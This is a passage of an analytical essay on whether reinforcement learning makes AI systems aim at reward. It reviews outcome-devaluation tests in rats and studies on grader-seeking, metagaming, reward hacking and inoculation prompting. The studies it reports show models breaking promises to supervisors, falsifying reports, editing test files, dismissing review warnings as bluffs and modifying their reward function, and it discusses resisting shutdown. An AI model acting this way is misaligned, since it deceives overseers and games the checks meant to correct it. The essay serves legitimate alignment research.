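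Competition between companies doesn't have to favor dangerous products either. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete partly on safety, and that flying has become much safer. They also credit regulation, and acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate because it has many uses and its developers understand its inner workings poorly.

They reply to the worry about poor understanding by noting that farmers bred plants and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA. That is true, but in their own example, attempts to breed better potatoes sometimes produced poisonous ones, because growers could see the traits they wanted but not the poison. Similarly, a company that selects models for appearing obedient may get models that are obedient only when someone is checking. Human choice makes selfishness less likely only to the extent that people can detect it.

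Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that a selfish system would hide its motives to avoid elimination. They object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. This seems a fair criticism of the argument from natural selection, but a system could come to protect itself for another reason. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that achieving an end that people have given a system requires certain conditions, especially over a long period. For example, a system may need to keep running for a month to finish a month-long project. If it can plan, it might resist shutdown for that reason, even though nobody selected it for survival. Boudry and Friederich mention this line of argument but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

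They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money over many generations, the systems would probably strive for survival and resist people who tried to switch them off. That outcome seems most likely if the systems could plan and kept meeting new obstacles. In a more predictable environment, fixed habits of copying might be enough for the systems to spread as bacteria do, without aiming at survival.

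## Experiments that separate what was reinforced from what is aimed at

Psychologists have a standard test for whether a rat presses a lever from habit or to get food. They make the food worthless and see whether the rat keeps pressing. *Predictive representations* (2024) traces this procedure, called outcome devaluation, to work Adams and Dickinson published in 1981.

The rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat until it is full or, in a version described in *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), pairs the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, but pressing no longer delivers food. If it did, even a rat acting from habit would soon stop, because each press would have a bad result. With no food delivered, a rat that immediately presses less than usual must be combining two things it learned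 separately, that the lever gives this food and that the food is now bad.

Rats tend to press less after moderate training, but often keep pressing after extensive training. More reinforcement can therefore make an animal's behavior less sensitive to the outcome that reinforced it, which counts against treating a long history of reward as strong evidence of an aim.

Neuroscientists often attribute goal-directed behavior to planning with a model of the environment, and habits to model-free learning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some researchers now doubt this and think habits come from repetition. It adds that habit and goal-directed control can both contribute to the same action, so both may influence a rat that presses half as often after devaluation.

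An animal or person can also fail the test because they don't know which response earns which outcome, rather than because of habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) discusses patients who seemed to rely too much on habit but also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Someone who learns that a food is spoiled but doesn't know which button earns it can't tell which button to avoid.

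The same paper proposes two ways to run the test on a trained agent. Researchers could set the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The silent version won't work on a policy like the frozen lever policy, which can't detect its rewards. Telling the agent works only if it understands language, and a language model might stop pursuing the outcome simply because people in its training text stop in such situations. The paper also warns that an agent can solve simple devaluation tasks in many ways.

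If the outcome is reward itself, researchers can't easily make it worthless, but they can change what earns it. Psychologists also accept this kind of evidence, since they call behavior goal-directed if it changes when the link between action and outcome changes. For a language model, researchers have to change what the model believes about its reward without also suggesting how it should respond.

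### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) came close to doing this. The researchers tested whether models do what users and developers want or what the models believe the grader (the automated process that scores their outputs) rewards. These motives lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers made them conflict.

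In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents, which described what the grader and users liked but never how AI models responded, so neither copy could imitate an example. If both copies then wrote code in the style that the grader preferred in their own documents, they were following the grader.

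An earlier version of the test failed because it described only one party's preference. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out this explanation.

The researchers could recognize that failure because they already knew what the model had learned to pursue. Such known cases are important for checking whether a test works. In a 2025 Anthropic study of hidden objectives, Marks and colleagues had used similar documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved in line with those preferences. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's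 leadership. On short Python problems, their improved test correctly identified the party the model was trained to please each time. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences, the grader-pleasing model's use of one coding style differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies.

On three of four sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers suspect its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. That is plausible, since the trained model did lean further toward users than the original. But the result also means the test can miss an aim that someone tried to plant. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have planted only surface patterns, which could be easier or harder to detect than an aim that developed over a long training run.

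They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning that built up the abilities of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so the checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

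The most striking results came from an honesty task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete its coding assignment only by using it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, it was the other way around.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
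|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column gives the odds of breaking the promise under one belief divided by the odds under the other. This ratio is useful because percentages already near 0 or 100 can't move much closer to those limits. Højmark and colleagues use its logarithm to compare coding styles for the same reason.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behavior, even though the documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. This resembles a rat that stops pressing a lever when its food goes bad. The late checkpoint also responded to the documents much more strongly than the early one in a second task, which involved deciding whether to falsify regulatory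 reports.

In these tasks, the late checkpoint largely passes the test for aiming at the grader's approval, because it changes its behavior when it believes that something else will earn approval. The training record alone doesn't show this, since the early checkpoint had also learned from reward but changed its behavior far less. The result therefore supports the third view, that aims depend on how a system works now. Someone who holds the fourth view can say that "it wants the grader's approval" predicts the late checkpoint much better than the early one. Butlin's account probably implies that both have a goal, because both learned from reward over whole episodes, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

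More training made o3 more sensitive to what earns reward, whereas it often makes rats less sensitive. This may be because the rats repeated a single response while o3 trained on many tasks, and varied conditions may favor systems that track an outcome. But a single training run is weak evidence for this explanation.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding problems. Both had learned to earn reward by editing the files that tested their code. They followed the grader's stylistic preferences more closely than the original models did. On short Python problems, the average gap in one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. A habit of editing test files wouldn't change how a model writes loops, so the training seems to have strengthened a broader tendency, at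 least in gpt-oss-120b.

A negative result from this method would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have learned the grader's preference well enough, like the patients who knew little about which response earned which outcome. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times, and the models didn't always recall the documents while working on a task. The method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

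### What models write about reward

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same o3 training run and found that the model wrote more and more in its reasoning about how its tasks were graded or monitored. They call this "metagaming". Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

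In one task, a model had to answer a survey about upgrades it might receive, then give a copy of its answers to a safety board that could refuse them. It wrote that it had to decide what to tell the board "to maximize final reward". Turner's four readings of such statements give different predictions about what the model would do if circumstances changed:

- If "reward" is only loose talk for doing well, the model should keep doing the task well even if it learns that the grader wants something else.
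- If it is repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, the words could appear without affecting its choices.
- If it wants reward as a means to something else, it should lose interest once reward no longer helps with that.
- If it wants reward for its own sake, it should keep seeking reward even when nothing else depends on it.

The results on broken promises count against the first reading for the late o3 checkpoint, because changing its beliefs about the grader greatly changed what it did. They also show that the model did more than talk about reward. But a model that imitates reward-seeking AI systems could imitate their actions as well as their words. On the third view, such a model would aim at reward if the imitation guided its choices reliably enough, wherever the habit came from.

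The last two readings are the hardest to separate. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, an instruction asks the model for one kind of number, while a hint indicates that another kind will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when it had to decode the hint from an extremely obscure programming language. When the instructions warned that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, it sometimes followed the hint anyway, and in some of these cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

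The post's author wrote in the discussion that the correct interpretation of this model is "we can't tell what it is". A commenter disagreed, arguing that only a model close to wanting reward for its own sake would misbehave so openly, because a model with a longer-term plan would hide its misbehavior. The author replied that the model had not yet been through safety training, so it had no particular reason to treat open misbehavior as risky. The author added that a model that wants reward as a means to something else might have learned simply to go after reward, since that usually worked. The reply seems right to me. The experiment shows that the late checkpoint often chose reward over instructions, but it doesn't show why.

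A model can follow users' wishes in order to please a grader. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in a prompt, one model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. Someone who saw only its answer would have counted it as loyal to users. This was one reason the researchers taught models about the grader through fine-tuning instead.

The absence of such writing is also ambiguous. In the regulatory report task, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of o3's attempts at the late checkpoint to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 percent to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write about the grader. Others doubt that the writing ever meant much. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's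 interpretation of the transcripts and invites readers to judge for themselves.

Researchers can also look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When the researchers suppressed it, the model's behavior changed and its reward in training fell. This is the kind of evidence that would support the first view, because it shows that the representation was helping the model earn reward, and training may have maintained it for that reason. By itself, it doesn't show that the model was aiming at reward.

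METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, their main motive seemed to be understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing answer keys. This suggests that the agents were planning around the score, which a record of past rewards wouldn't establish. But they could have wanted a high score either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

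### Turner's criteria for a reward optimizer

Turner predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has said what would prove him wrong. He requires a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication showing a system that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward. It must do so more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks.
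2. This behavior emerged from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, perhaps by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete a task isn't enough.

The late o3 checkpoint partly meets the first condition. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time, even though breaking it was the only way to finish the task. Honesty alone can't explain this, because the same checkpoint usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. But two tasks about honesty are not very diverse. The checkpoint probably meets the second condition, since the documents changed its beliefs about the grader without telling it to seek reward. It doesn't meet the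 third, because it earned approval by doing what it thought the grader liked and didn't try to alter the reward.

The third condition makes these criteria stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which requires only that a system reliably choose reward over the task. A model that always left tasks unfinished when that got it more reward, but never touched the reward function, would fit the definition without counting against the prediction. Failing to find a system that meets all three conditions therefore wouldn't show that there are no reward optimizers.

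Turner's main evidence so far comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They tried to lead Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The count may depend on what qualifies as a modification, but even ten times as many cases would be about a quarter of one percent of trials.

This result supports the third view in one respect, because learning to exploit flaws in a task didn't reliably produce a system that went after its reward function. But it provides little evidence about whether the model aimed at reward in less drastic ways. A person who wants money may never consider robbing a bank, and a model that wants reward may likewise try to earn it through its answers without considering changing how it is calculated. The result also isn't evidence against the second view, since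 a system can have a goal in Butlin's sense without representing its reward. Finally, the result is two years old, and later models reason much more about their graders.

Turner's second prediction is about where any reward optimizer would come from. To refute it, someone would have to find a system that meets the three conditions and then show that the model wasn't just imitating stories about AI. They could do this by getting the same result from a model trained without text about AI, by removing the model's stereotypes of misbehaving AI systems and finding that the behavior persists, or by giving other credible evidence that reinforcement learning alone caused it. These requirements concern the origin of the aim, but on the third and fourth views, a model that learned from science fiction to seek reward would still be seeking reward.

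### When the same answers teach different lessons

Another way to separate reinforcement from aims is to control which answers training reinforces and see what else changes. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest answers, and this made it cheat more.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. When the prompt encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, the model hacked 28 percent of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on these examples with the original prompt and another copy with the encouragement removed.

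The copy trained with the original prompt hacked less afterward, as expected. The other copy hacked more on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution in its training was honest.

The reasoning that came before the solutions probably explains the result. The model mentioned the tests in about half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32 percent, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20 percent. With the encouraging prompt removed, the model was learning to think about the tests without being asked.

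An example with invented numbers shows how this could increase hacking. Suppose that before training, a model sets out to pass the tests in 10 percent of its attempts and hacks in half of those, so it hacks in 5 percent of all attempts. After training, it sets out to pass the tests in 32 percent of its attempts but hacks in only 30 percent of those, because it was trained only on honest solutions. It now hacks in 9.6 percent of all attempts. If the model had instead started by setting out to pass the tests in 60 percent of its attempts, again hacking in half of those, its overall hacking rate would have fallen from 30 percent to 9.6 percent.

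Training other models on the same examples raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. Even so, every model hacked more after training without the encouraging prompt than after training with it. The effect therefore doesn't depend only on a hidden pattern that GPT-4o-mini alone could pick up from its own writing.

In Sober's terms, the filter selected *for* honest solutions, and there was selection *of* the reasoning that came with them. But fine-tuning then made the entire text of each example more likely, so it strengthened the reasoning about tests as directly as the solutions. Whether "training" selected for that reasoning depends on which step we mean, as it did with the coin and the wall.

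Turner took the result as support for his claim that training strengthens the computations that lead to reward, though he had earlier withdrawn the claim in its general form. A commenter pointed out that the experiment shows only that training on a written line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common. The training might not strengthen the internal computation that produced the text, because a different computation might be the easiest way to make the text more likely. Other readers suggested training on the solutions without the reasoning to see whether the effect disappears, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

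Even with these limits, the experiment is strong evidence against inferring a system's aims from its successful outputs. This supports the third view, because identifying the aims would have required knowing how the model reached its answers. It doesn't count against the second view, since the copies learned by imitating fixed examples rather than from the consequences of their actions.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did almost the reverse. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, only on solutions that cheated by writing a test's expected result directly into the code. In some runs, they added an instruction to each training prompt to write code that would pass only the test provided, then removed it when they tested the model. Models trained with the instruction cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than those trained on the same answers without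 it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt.

The researchers also tested a case much like the policy with two cues. They trained two models to score restaurant reviews, using the same reviews and correct scores for both. Every review that mentioned ambiance was favorable, and every other review was not. One model's training prompts also told it to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance. In the test, the researchers reversed the pattern. The model trained without that instruction had learned to use mentions of ambiance and did badly, while the model trained with it did much better.

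This makes sense given what each model still had to learn. Suppose a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 5 percent with an ordinary prompt and 80 percent when the prompt asks for cheating. If we treat the whole answer as a single choice, the first training update pushes the model toward it in proportion to one minus its probability, or 0.95 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. When the model's existing habit of following instructions already produces the answer, a new habit of cheating would lower the loss very little. The first view can therefore explain the result well, because what training stabilizes depends on what lowers the loss *in that context*.

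Some of the results fit this explanation better than others. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, instructions that produced more of the bad behavior before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But in the Qwen 2 experiment, the instructions helped even though none of them made the original model cheat. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way.

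Azarbal describes a related remedy called recontextualization, which reverses the perfect-labels experiment. The model writes its answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trains on them under prompts that are more tolerant of it. If the earlier result came from reasoning that carried over from the original prompt, this method should carry over good reasoning instead.

These methods don't necessarily remove the unwanted trait. A second 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* studied training on insecure code, which can make a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. The researchers added a prompt during training that described the model as malicious and evil, and afterward the model behaved well under ordinary prompts. But the malicious behavior returned when they told it "You are evil". Telling it that it wrote insecure code, or even secure code, also brought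 back some of the behavior.
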